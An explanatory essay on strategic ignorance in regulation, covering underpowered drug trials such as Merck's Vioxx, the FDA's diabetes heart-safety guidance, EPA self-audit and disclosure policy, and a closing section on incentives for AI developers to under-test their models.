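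A drug company has a lot of freedom over what it looks for. Until December 2008, makers of diabetes drugs only had to show that their products lowered blood sugar, according to American Medical News (2009), even though people with type 2 diabetes have two to four times the usual risk of heart disease. A company could skip a long trial of heart safety without breaking any rule. It could also run a trial too small to learn much from the heart attacks it recorded.

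### How a small trial hides harm

Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug being tested, and the drug doubles the rate to 2%. If 500 patients take the drug and 500 take a placebo (a dummy pill), there will be, on average, ten heart attacks in the drug group and five in the placebo group. Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With groups of this size, the difference would have to be about eight heart attacks, so the trial would probably miss the danger.

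Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the power of a trial. It depends on the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups varies by chance. For n patients in each group, the standard error here is

√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n].

With 500 patients per group, the standard error of the gap is 0.77 percentage points, so the true gap of one point is 1.3 standard errors. The usual test requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which the trial will find only about a quarter of the time. The table repeats the calculation for larger trials and for a drug that raises the rate by 30% instead of doubling it.

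| Patients in each group | Expected heart attacks if the drug doubles the rate (placebo, drug) | Chance of detecting a doubling | Chance of detecting a 30% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5, 10 | 26% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10, 20 | 45% | 9% |
| 2,500 | 25, 50 | 83% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 100, 200 | Over 99% | 51% |

A company can also weaken a trial without recruiting fewer people. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year, only 0.25% have one in three months. A three-month trial with 2,500 patients per group would then detect a doubling of that risk about 30% of the time. Choosing younger and healthier patients has a similar effect, because few of them would have heart attacks.

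These choices often have ordinary motives. A trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths is slow and expensive, and *Getting It Right* describes the resulting pressure to run a smaller trial that measures an intermediate sign of illness instead. But most small trials of a harmful drug would find no significant difference, and the company could then truthfully report that it found none.

### Vioxx from approval to withdrawal

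Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Older painkillers of its kind block both COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation, and COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers, but it also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx blocked only COX-2, and some scientists suspected that this might encourage blood clots.

The FDA's medical reviewers raised concerns about Vioxx's cardiovascular safety before approval. Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that they found it hard to draw meaningful conclusions from so few events, with patients on different doses for different lengths of time. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, later told senators that seeing no evidence of risk among 5,000 patients had been "pretty reassuring", according to the Senate Finance Committee's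 *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). Even a year-long trial that split those patients into two equal groups would have had about an 83% chance of detecting a doubling of a 1% risk. With mixed doses and shorter treatment, the chance would have been lower.

Merck had already started a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems. They also had more heart attacks, 0.5% compared with 0.1%, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*.

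Merck learned in March 2000 that patients in its VIGOR trial had more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, and it sent the results to the FDA in June. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck concluded that naproxen was the better explanation, citing the drug's aspirin-like effect on clotting and two placebo trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, which showed no difference in heart events. Green, in *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics*, objects that no clinical trial had shown that naproxen protects the heart.

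Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research laboratories, wrote in an internal email that the heart events "are clearly there" and came from the way Vioxx worked. According to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*, Merck's general counsel later said that this was a first impression, written on the day the results arrived. But Scolnick was still in "minor agony" in April 2000, when he proposed a study that would give 10,000 patients Vioxx and another 10,000 Tylenol. Without it, he wrote, Merck would not "know for sure what is going on". Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) describes his testimony that the Vioxx team rejected the study because long-term use of Tylenol can damage the kidneys.

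In 2002 Merck came close to running a different heart trial of Vioxx. It would have enrolled 20,000 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, and produced data by March 2004. Merck had contacted outside researchers to oversee the trial and written a 70-page protocol, but its executives stopped the work in mid-March 2002, days before the researchers planned to send the protocol to the FDA. California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck’s Knowledge of Vioxx Risk*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Merck was then finishing heated negotiations with the FDA over the drug's label. Merck said the talks had no bearing on its decision and that it had doubted whether a study of such high-risk patients would settle the question. In April the FDA approved a label with a precaution about heart risk.

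The answer finally came from APPROVe, a three-year trial of about 2,600 people that tested whether Vioxx prevented the return of colon polyps, small growths that can become cancerous. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo. The outside board monitoring the trial's safety alerted Merck in late September 2004, and within a week the company withdrew the drug, whose annual sales had reached $2.5 billion.

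Topol, a cardiologist, thinks this discovery was luck. The polyp trial had excluded anyone with known heart disease, and by the method used above, about three in ten trials of its size would miss a difference as large as the one it found. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told PBS that the trial would have shown no difference if it had stopped at 18 months.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (rofecoxib is the drug's generic name) multiplies the 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe by more than 80 million users to get about 1.3 million. That is probably much too high, because it assumes that every user had the same risk as people who took the drug for up to three years. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates about 100,000 unnecessary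 heart attacks in the United States.

### What the documents show about Merck's motive

The documents show that Scolnick, Merck's research chief, thought only a dedicated trial could settle the question, and that Merck considered two such trials and ran neither. They also show that Merck executives feared a label warning would hurt sales, and that Scolnick called the FDA's proposed wording "ugly cubed". They don't prove that Merck dropped either trial because it feared the result.

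The most direct evidence of that motive comes from a partisan source, a law firm. Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline* states that Merck executives rejected a heart study in May 2000 and quotes them as noting that "the implied message is not favorable". This could mean that they feared what the study might find, or that merely announcing it would have suggested a problem with the drug. In either case they would have been weighing the study's effect on sales, but only the first would be a clear case of strategic ignorance.

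Topol infers that Merck valued sales over safety, because a suitable trial would have cost a fraction of the more than $100 million a year that it spent on advertising to consumers. A lawyer whom Merck commissioned to investigate concluded instead that its managers genuinely believed the naproxen explanation. Green replies that sincerity is the wrong standard for a drug company, which should rely on sound data and take every reasonable step to protect patients. Krumholz, Hines and colleagues (2007) drew on many court documents for *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, but they had taken part in the litigation at the plaintiffs' request.

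Gilmartin also told the senators that it would have been unethical to leave people in pain on a placebo for years. Merck had instead arranged with the FDA to count heart events in APPROVe and two other large placebo trials, which had about 24,000 patients in all. Gilmartin thought no other plan would have produced an answer much sooner. Topol proposed solving the ethical problem by studying people who had both heart disease and arthritis, since there was some reason to hope the drug would help their arteries by reducing inflammation. The trial Merck cancelled in 2002 would have studied patients with heart disease.

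Comparing the trials Merck ran with the ones it dropped is a better test of motive. The three trials in its plan tested whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, prevent prostate cancer or improve survival after bowel cancer. Each could have given the drug a new use, and Merck found an ethical way to give thousands of people a placebo for years. It never completed a trial designed mainly to measure heart risk. This fits strategic ignorance, but it also fits a company that believed its drug was safe and spent accordingly. Merck did add heart measurements to the trials it ran, which a company determined to stay ignorant would have avoided.

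Merck could also have learned more by combining results it already had. A 2009 analysis pooled its placebo trials and found that, by June 2001, patients on Vioxx had a 35% higher rate of death or clot-related events such as heart attacks and strokes, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Merck rejected the analysis, as ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* reports. Pooling trials costs a company almost nothing, but a company that never does it can stay ignorant of a danger that its own records would reveal. If it pools them and withholds the result, it is concealing the danger.

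### Concealed results and trial registers

The diabetes drug Avandia is a clearer case of concealment. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham (later part of GlaxoSmithKline), ran a trial comparing it with a rival drug, Actos, and did not publish the results, which were unfavourable to Avandia. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data about Avandia to the FDA. Unlike a company that never runs a trial, GlaxoSmithKline had findings to report, and prosecutors could compare what it knew with what it had told the regulator.

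Hiding a trial's result can be as deadly as not running the trial. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeat in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Nobody published the trial, and drugs of this class probably went on to cause about 50,000 premature deaths a year in the United States in the 1980s.

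A trial register is a public list where researchers enter each trial, and the outcome it will measure, before it begins. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes three trials of the drug gabapentin for migraine that a register would have made harder to misrepresent. All three failed on their main outcome. One was published with a main outcome that the researchers seem to have redefined, another was never published, and favourable preliminary results were presented from the third. Since 2007, companies in the United States have also had to post results publicly within a year of a trial's end, according to ABC News.

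A register can't reveal a trial that nobody started, and it may lead companies to start fewer. In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (2009), Dahm, González and Porteiro use a model to show that compulsory registration, combined with a database where firms may choose to post results, can make every trial and result public. But firms in the model then run fewer trials, because they gain less from them when they can't publish the good results and hide the bad ones. As in the models of sellers who must disclose what they learn, a rule against hiding results has to be paired with one that requires firms to investigate.

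### The FDA makes diabetes drug makers find out

In December 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that their drugs did not raise heart risk to an unacceptable extent (*Diabetes Mellitus*, 2008). This was formally only a recommendation, but companies had good reason to follow it because the FDA decides which drugs may go on sale.

The FDA set limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious heart events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among the others. A trial can only estimate this ratio, so researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true ratio in 95 of 100 such trials. The FDA looked at the top of that range:

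- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it could apply for approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to bring the top of the range below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company would generally need no further heart trial.

A small trial no longer helped the company. If a company gives its drug to 500 patients and a placebo to 500, and five people in each group have heart attacks, the usual test finds no difference. But the top of the confidence interval is about 3.5, far above the FDA's first limit, so the company has to keep collecting data until it can exclude a large risk.

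For a drug with no effect on the heart, a company needs about 122 heart events to have a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 611 for the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events would take about 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 patients followed for three years. The company could enroll fewer patients by recruiting people more likely to have heart attacks, the opposite of what it would do to hide a risk. The FDA asked for such patients, including older people and people with kidney problems, and for an independent committee to judge each heart event without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

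The approach was weaker for trials that companies could finish after approval. Psaty (2004), a professor of medicine and epidemiology, had told the Vioxx hearing that such studies should be completed soon after a drug goes on sale. A company that sells the drug during the trial earns money from every month of delay, and a bad result could end those sales. It therefore has a reason to finish late, similar to the reason other firms have to avoid testing, so a required trial also needs a deadline.

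### What the diabetes trials found

By October 2018 companies had completed heart trials for eight diabetes drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk Assessments* (2018). None found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow, such as heart attacks). But in a large trial of saxagliptin, more patients on the drug than on placebo went into hospital with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. A company that had only measured blood sugar would probably have missed this. The FDA's limits would not have caught it either, because they mainly covered heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The trial revealed it because it was large and also recorded other heart problems.

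Some of the trials found unexpected benefits. When the FDA issued the guidance, nobody had convincingly shown that any approved diabetes drug reduced heart risk. RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation, reports that the trials led the FDA to approve empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death in some patients with type 2 diabetes. Companies had always had a reason to look for such a benefit, since it would help sell the drug. They evidently undervalued the information, perhaps because they thought a benefit unlikely and a bad result expensive.

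The guidance's effect is hard to isolate, because new kinds of diabetes drug arrived in the same years and some companies might have run large heart trials without it. The lack of ischaemic harm may mean that the drugs were safe for the heart and companies spent heavily to confirm it, or that the guidance led companies to abandon risky drugs before they reached a large trial. The completed trials can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't include drugs abandoned early.

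The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), cited the reassuring results and the views of the agency's advisers, who wanted further trials after approval only where earlier ones had shown signs of risk. The draft asks instead for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in late-stage trials that include at least 600 patients with heart disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease.

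Under the new approach, whether a company must run a larger trial depends more on what its early trials find. Suppose a comparison group of the same size is followed for as long, and 1% of its patients have a heart event each year. Trials meeting the 4,000 patient-year minimum would then detect a doubling of the risk about 96% of the time, but a 30% increase only about 24% of the time. If a company's trials miss a moderate risk, there is no sign of danger to justify another trial. Still, the minimum size prevents a company from avoiding the larger trial by making the early ones tiny, as it could have done before 2008. Because eight drugs had produced no sign of ischaemic harm, the FDA's decision to accept a greater chance of missing a moderate risk seems reasonable.

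### What carries over to other industries

The FDA's method can work wherever people can count the harm. An AI developer could face the same kind of limit in a trial that measures how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. If 20% of novices complete a task with only the internet and 40% complete it with the model, a trial with 25 people in each group will detect the difference about a third of the time. A trial with 100 in each group will detect it almost 90% of the time. A developer that had to show that the model raised the success rate by less than a stated amount would have a reason to pay for the larger trial.

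Outside monitoring can also be used elsewhere. Merck did not control when APPROVe revealed the danger, because an independent board saw the safety data first. This safeguard depends on the board being independent, but the head of the board that monitored VIGOR received a two-year consulting contract from Merck two weeks before that trial ended.

Other features of drug regulation are harder to copy. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the company has produced the data, but no American agency has that power over AI models. Heart attacks are common enough that a trial can count hundreds of them, whereas a limit for an AI model would have to apply to a stand-in, such as success at a laboratory task, and even a tight limit would leave the actual danger uncertain. A drug also stays the same during its trial, but a three-year trial of an AI model would end long after the developer had replaced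 it, and by then users might have found ways to get more out of the model than the testers did.

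## Pollution, chemicals and self-monitoring

Pollution regulators depend on firms to measure themselves, because no agency has enough inspectors to check every pipe. To comply with the law at its Texas plants in the 1990s, Occidental Petroleum had to test 140,000 points for leaks, which produced between four and seven million readings. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) uses this example to show that a firm often cannot obey the law without investigating itself, and explains why it may prefer not to investigate.

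An emission limit usually applies whether or not the firm knows it is over the limit, so a factory can break the law by pouring too much waste into a river even if nobody has measured it. Measuring the waste makes the duty to stop harder to escape. Other environmental duties, such as reporting a chemical's dangers or repairing a leak, begin when someone finds the problem.

### Reporting a chemical's dangers

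Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, companies that make, process or distribute chemicals must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. Section 8(e) does not require them to run studies, although other parts of the act let EPA require testing.

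Suppose a company makes a solvent that might cause cancer. If the company commissions a long study in rats and finds tumours, it must report them. EPA may then restrict the solvent, customers may switch to something else, and sick workers will have evidence for a lawsuit. If the company commissions no study, it has nothing to report. It could also commission a study with too few rats to reveal the risk.

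A company breaks section 8(e) if it finds tumours in a study and does not report them, but not if it decides against running the study. Amnesties for late reports and prosecutions for withholding them can therefore uncover only studies that exist.

Such duties rarely came up in Pfaff and Sanchirico's figures on violations from 1994 to 1999. Breaches of section 8 as a whole, which also contains routine reporting and record-keeping rules, made up 0.4% of the violations that firms disclosed under an EPA leniency policy and 0.3% of those in EPA's ordinary administrative cases. The low numbers could mean that firms reported properly, that they hid their studies well, or that they had little to report because they had not looked.

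### Looking for leaks

Refineries have thousands of valves, pumps and joints that can leak harmful vapour. They must by law check these parts regularly and repair any leak they find, so a refinery can't legally avoid repairs by skipping the checks. It can still save money by doing them poorly, for example by rushing its technicians past each joint.

Suppose a refinery has 100,000 such points and 2% of them leak. A crew that detects 90% of the leaks will find 1,800 to repair, and a crew that detects half will find 1,000. The second crew is cheaper to employ, and the refinery can truthfully report that it found leaks at only 1% of the points.

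Regulators can catch this kind of weak testing by repeating the tests. An inspector as careful as the first crew would expect to find about 45 leaks in 2,500 points, whereas the refinery's reported rate implies 25. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Some of the extra leaks might have started after the refinery's own check, and the comparison can't show whether its managers wanted a careless crew or merely had one. But it does measure the catch rate, because a refinery has many thousands of similar parts and an inspector can be fairly sure whether each one leaks. Outsiders have neither advantage when they check an AI developer's tests.

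A second rule gives the refinery less control over what is found. It requires refineries to measure benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, in the air at the edge of their sites. If the benzene rises above the action level set in the regulation, the refinery has to find the cause and correct it. Vapour from a leak that a hurried crew missed can still reach the monitors, so the refinery gains less from using such a crew. Inspectors still need to check that the refinery runs the monitors honestly. Benzene at the boundary is also closer to what the public cares about than a count of leaking valves, because neighbours might breathe it.

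### Why firms feared their own audits

Many violations are harder to measure than leaks. A firm may have stored waste in the wrong place, failed to get a permit or never filed a form. It can look for such problems with an environmental audit, a systematic review of whether its plants comply with the law.

Pfaff and Sanchirico list ways an audit can hurt the firm that conducts it. A disgruntled employee may report the findings to the regulator. Loyal employees may have to testify under oath. Opponents in a later lawsuit may obtain the documents, or someone may mail them to EPA anonymously. If an audit raised the chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, and the fine was $1 million, the firm's expected fine would rise by $200,000, not counting the cost of any repairs.

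Firms could also point to several well-publicised cases from the early 1990s. Companies had discovered that practices they thought harmless were producing illegal emissions, reported this to regulators, and received large fines for violations that the regulators might never have found. The best-known case involved Coors in Colorado.

State legislatures responded by protecting firms that audited themselves. Some laws gave audit documents a legal privilege, which kept them out of court. Others gave firms immunity from penalties for violations they reported and corrected. By August 2001, 26 states had passed at least one of these kinds of law, and 20 had both. EPA thought these laws went much too far and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that adopted them.

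EPA offered something narrower in its Audit Policy of December 1995. The policy divides a fine into a "gravity" part, based on how serious the violation was, and an "economic benefit" part, equal to what the firm saved by not complying. EPA drops the whole gravity part if a firm finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly, corrects it and meets several other conditions. It drops 75% of that part if the firm found the violation some other way. EPA may still collect the economic benefit. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, explains that otherwise a firm could break the law deliberately, keep the savings and then confess.

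A firm now has 21 days to report a violation after discovering it. EPA counts a violation as discovered once any employee or agent has "an objectively reasonable basis" for believing that it has, or may have, occurred. A firm therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving a strong suspicion unconfirmed, but the deadline doesn't start if nobody has looked closely enough to have a reason for suspicion.

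The policy also excludes violations that a firm finds through legally required monitoring, so a refinery that detects a violation during a compulsory leak check gets no discount. This makes sense if the aim is to reward only monitoring that firms would not otherwise do, but the policy doesn't encourage them to do the compulsory checks more carefully.

### What firms chose to disclose

EPA's own staff judged the policy a success. Stoner and Gibson (1999), in *EPA's Audit Policy Spells Success for Corporate Users*, report an anonymous survey of 252 companies that had made disclosures. Of the 50 that replied, 44 said they would use the policy again. The survey reached only companies that had already come forward, so it can't explain why other firms didn't disclose. The response to an EPA campaign gives a better idea of how reluctant firms were. In August 1998, EPA wrote to about 1,000 industrial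 organic chemical plants, offering leniency to those that audited themselves by the end of January. It received about 45 disclosures, though many covered more than one plant.

Some disclosures concerned real pollution. American Airlines found in a nationwide audit that it had been fuelling vehicles at ten locations with high-sulphur jet fuel, and paid a $95,000 penalty equal to what it had saved. Stoner and Gibson count 73 violations disclosed in the policy's first three years that involved unauthorised activities such as releasing pollutants or storing waste illegally. Hundreds of others concerned missing reports, labels, records or training.

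Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed, in 137 cases EPA handled under its Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999, with many thousands that EPA found by its ordinary methods over the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those that EPA found. The most common disclosure, at 58%, was a failure to notify the authorities of hazardous materials under one section of an emergency-planning law. That section hardly appeared in EPA's ordinary cases. The most common violation in EPA's administrative cases was discharging pollutants into water without permission, which almost no firm disclosed.

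Some of this comes from one company, GTE, which disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. Of these, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A few large cases could distort the percentages, since the 35 largest of the 137 cases contained nearly nine-tenths of the violations. But Pfaff and Sanchirico report that if they counted only the first violation in each case, the two main types of paperwork violation would still account for over 70% of cases.

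A missing form can matter more than a small leak, because firefighters may need to know what is inside a burning building. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore compared the fines that EPA proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 per violation for disclosures, $17,800 for administrative cases and $527,236 for cases that went to court. Disclosed violations usually drew smaller fines than others under the same section of the same law. For breaking the rules on new chemicals, for example, the average was $11,994 for disclosures and $35,820 for administrative cases. About half of EPA's ordinary records listed no fine, so these averages are approximate, but the gap would have remained even if all the missing fines had been zero.

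### Several reasons for the same pattern

These figures are good evidence that firms reported selectively. They are much weaker evidence that firms avoided looking, because Pfaff and Sanchirico could see what firms disclosed but not what they had investigated. A firm might have audited only its paperwork and not its smokestacks. It might have audited both and repaired the smokestacks without reporting the problem, which would have been good for the public. Or it might have found illegal emissions and let them continue.

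The design of the discount could produce the pattern even if every firm audited thoroughly. Suppose a firm has found a violation that carries a total fine F, of which a fraction x is the gravity part. If the firm reports it, it pays only the economic benefit, F(1 − x). If it keeps quiet and has a probability p of being caught, it expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when

x > 1 − p.

The size of the fine doesn't affect the comparison. A firm with a 10% chance of being caught should report only violations for which gravity makes up more than 90% of the fine. Missing paperwork easily meets that threshold, because a firm saves very little by not filing a form. In GTE's case, the economic benefit was $52,264 and the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Illegal emissions often don't meet it, because the firm may have saved a great deal by not buying pollution controls.

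Private lawsuits also give firms more reason to keep quiet about illegal emissions than about paperwork violations. American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters in some circumstances, and a firm that admits to illegal emissions may give them evidence. A corrected paperwork violation generally can't support such a suit. Missing forms may also be cheaper to find than illegal emissions, in which case firms would disclose more of them simply because they found more.

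A firm that audits itself and quietly fixes a violation gets no discount on its fine if EPA later discovers the violation, because the firm never disclosed it. Pfaff and Sanchirico think the disclosure requirement is unnecessary. They had proposed in a 2000 paper that a fine be reduced to the extent that the firm's own audit helped the regulator detect the violation.

EPA sometimes agreed on penalties with a firm before the firm audited itself. Under an agreement that Stoner and Gibson describe, Arizona Chemical was to audit six plants for compliance with the Toxic Substances Control Act over 12 months. The agreement fixed penalties in advance for violations that did not qualify for leniency and capped the total at $1 million. The firm therefore knew its maximum penalty before it started, though it could still find problems that were expensive to fix.

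### Disclosure and future inspections

Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some firms may disclose small violations as a "red herring", to make regulators less interested in their large ones. To test whether this could work, Stafford combined EPA's records of about 631,000 sites regulated for hazardous waste with a list of those that had disclosed any environmental violation in 2001, then checked which sites EPA and state inspectors visited in 2002.

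Only 325 of these sites had made a disclosure, and disclosing greatly reduced their chance of an inspection. Stafford estimates that the chance fell from 1.87% to 0.04% for a site with typical characteristics. For a typical site with a recent record of violations, it fell from 15.33% to 0.08%, so among sites that disclosed, those with a bad record were about as unlikely to be inspected as those with a good one.

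Sites expecting an inspection are more likely to disclose, so Stafford had to separate that effect from the effect of disclosure on later inspections. She used state immunity laws, which make disclosure cheaper but shouldn't affect which sites inspectors visit. Inspections clearly dropped after disclosure, though with only 325 disclosures the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A firm could therefore gain from admitting to a missing form if it had something worse to hide. Stafford warns of an "enforcement holiday" in which firms might commit more serious violations. She found a reward for strategic disclosure, but she couldn't tell from her data how many firms, if any, were seeking it.

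Her figures also show how little EPA could have learned about hazardous waste violations from the policy. Inspectors visited about 3% of sites in 2001 and found violations at roughly a third of those they visited. They tend to visit sites they suspect, so the rate elsewhere must be lower. But even if it were only a tenth as high, about 21,000 sites would have been in violation, and 325 disclosures would be less than 2% of that. Most of the other sites in violation either didn't know about their violations or didn't report them. About 89% of sites had gone five years without an inspection, so most firms had little reason to look for violations or report them.

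Stafford found that state immunity laws roughly doubled the small chance that a typical site would disclose a violation. Privilege laws, which keep audit documents out of court, had no significant effect on disclosure. They might still encourage firms to look for violations without encouraging them to report what they find, and a count of disclosures would miss that effect.

### Whether firms audit at all

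Researchers who want to study whether firms look for problems need a record of audits, but EPA doesn't require firms to say whether they conduct them. Michigan has a partial record, because a plant there must notify the state before an audit if it wants immunity for what the audit finds. The notice records the plant's decision to audit before anyone knows the result, much as a drug trial register does for trials.

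Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, used these notices to study 171 firms that each had more than one Michigan plant regulated under the Clean Air Act. At 155 of them, either every plant filed a notice between 1998 and 2003 or none did. This suggests that firms usually treat their plants alike, though a plant could audit without filing a notice.

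It isn't clear how much the public loses when a firm doesn't audit. Evans and her colleagues describe a study by Khanna and Widyawati in which plants complied better with air pollution law if their parent companies, all in the S&P 500, had audit programmes. Their own earlier study of hazardous waste in Michigan found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance. The two studies covered different laws, firms and periods. Evans and her colleagues also found that the estimated benefit depends on whether the analysis allows for how a firm makes decisions across its plants. Where audits and better compliance occur together, the audits may have led to improvements, or well-run firms may be more likely to do both.

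### A laboratory test of paying to find out

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, studied the decision in a laboratory, where they could control what participants knew and the penalty for being caught. Each of 180 students chose how much care to take in production, which set the chance of an accident anywhere from 5% to 95%. More care lowered both that chance and the student's earnings. An accident itself cost the student nothing, but there was a 60% chance of an official audit, and an audit that uncovered an accident brought a fine of $2.50. The expected fine for an accident was therefore $1.50.

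Every student first played this basic version and then six others, in varying orders, in which they could promise to report an accident in return for a smaller fine. They made their promises before learning whether an accident had happened. In three of these versions they found out for free, and in the other three they had to pay 20 cents to find out. Those who didn't pay could not report. The table gives the results for all 180 students, with the numbers of accidents and audits calculated from the students' choices.

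| Cost of finding out | Fine for a reported accident | Students promising to report | Expected accidents | Expected official audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version, no reporting | None offered | None | 91.7 | 108.0 |
| Free | $2.35 | 38 | 82.9 | 95.8 |
| Free | $1.50 | 79 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| Free | $0.97 | 117 | 111.6 | 61.3 |
| 20 cents | $1.50 | 66 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| 20 cents | $0.97 | 94 | 98.5 | 72.5 |
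| 20 cents | $0.60 | 134 | 118.7 | 51.0 |

When finding out was free, a reduced fine of $1.50 for reporting worked well. It equalled the expected fine for staying silent, so a student who cared only about average earnings had no reason to take less care than before. Accidents hardly changed, 79 students promised to report, and officials needed 24% fewer audits because they didn't have to check anyone who had confessed.

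Charging students 20 cents to look reduced the number who promised to report, from 117 to 94 when the reduced fine was $0.97 and from 79 to 66 when it was $1.50. The officials could win students back only by cutting the fine further, which made accidents cheaper. Murphy and Stranlund had calculated that a fine of $0.97 would just compensate someone maximising average earnings for the 20 cents. At that fine there were 98.5 expected accidents, 7% more than in the basic version, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). So a regulator that offers lower fines to encourage firms to investigate may learn about more violations but also cause more of them.

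The students who didn't pay were avoiding the price of the information and had no reason to fear the information itself, because the chance of an official audit was 60% whether or not they had looked. Murphy and Stranlund acknowledge that they did not test the effect of a firm's worry that its own findings will help the government catch it, and suggest that others could adapt their design to do so. The experiment therefore shows that costly tests discourage testing, but it doesn't show strategic ignorance. The stakes were also small, the students played only one round of each version for money, and the 60% chance of an audit was far higher than most real firms face.

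### EPA's policy in 2025 and 2026

The pattern that Pfaff and Sanchirico found seems to have lasted. By 2018 the EPA was receiving about 545 disclosures a year through its online system, and over half still concerned the emergency-planning law (Winston & Strawn, *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, 2018). The text of the Audit Policy still dates from 2000 (Mondaq, *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*).

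On 5 December 2025, EPA's acting head of enforcement issued a memorandum making "compliance first" the guiding principle for all civil enforcement (Pritzlaff, 2025, *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*). According to Geis and Patel's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy*, staff should rely more on informal help than on formal action, and should encourage firms to find and fix their own violations through self-audits and self-reporting. The approach was still in place six months later, according to Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026), which cautions firms against assuming that the risk of enforcement has gone.

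The memorandum encourages firms to check themselves but makes it harder for EPA staff to require outside checks. Beveridge & Diamond's *Compliance First* reports that settlements involving third-party audits or monitoring now need the approval of EPA's head of enforcement. A firm that has already broken the law may therefore be less likely to have outsiders examine its plants. An earlier memorandum, from March 2025, particularly affects refineries and power plants. National Law Review's *EPA’s Revised National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives* (2026) says that enforcement may no longer shut down any stage of energy production unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to health.

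These changes could make firms more or less willing to look for violations. If EPA is less likely to punish a violation, an audit's findings are less dangerous to the firm, and the fears that Pfaff and Sanchirico described should weaken. But the discount for disclosure is valuable only to a firm that thinks it is likely enough to be caught otherwise. Suppose gravity makes up 90% of the fine for a violation, so a firm that reports it pays only the other 10%. A firm that sees a 15% chance of being caught saves money on average by reporting. If the firm comes to believe that the chance is only 5%, keeping quiet costs less on average, and the firm has one less reason to look for the violation.

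## Whether AI developers have tested less or judged leniently

The most direct testimony that burdensome duties can distort an AI developer's judgment comes from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic. He helped METR develop the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, later advised Anthropic on carrying out its own, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. In February 2026 he described the "enormous amount of pressure" he had felt under Anthropic's old policy to declare that its models lacked the abilities named in the highest thresholds. He also felt pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

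Karnofsky doesn't identify any test that Anthropic cut short or any score that it explained away. He advised on the decisions he defends, so his report of the pressure is more credible than his judgment of the results. He had also been pushing to change the policy for about a year, partly because of that pressure. But employees rarely volunteer that their own company had a motive to misjudge a danger. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also justified its new policy partly by arguing that the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

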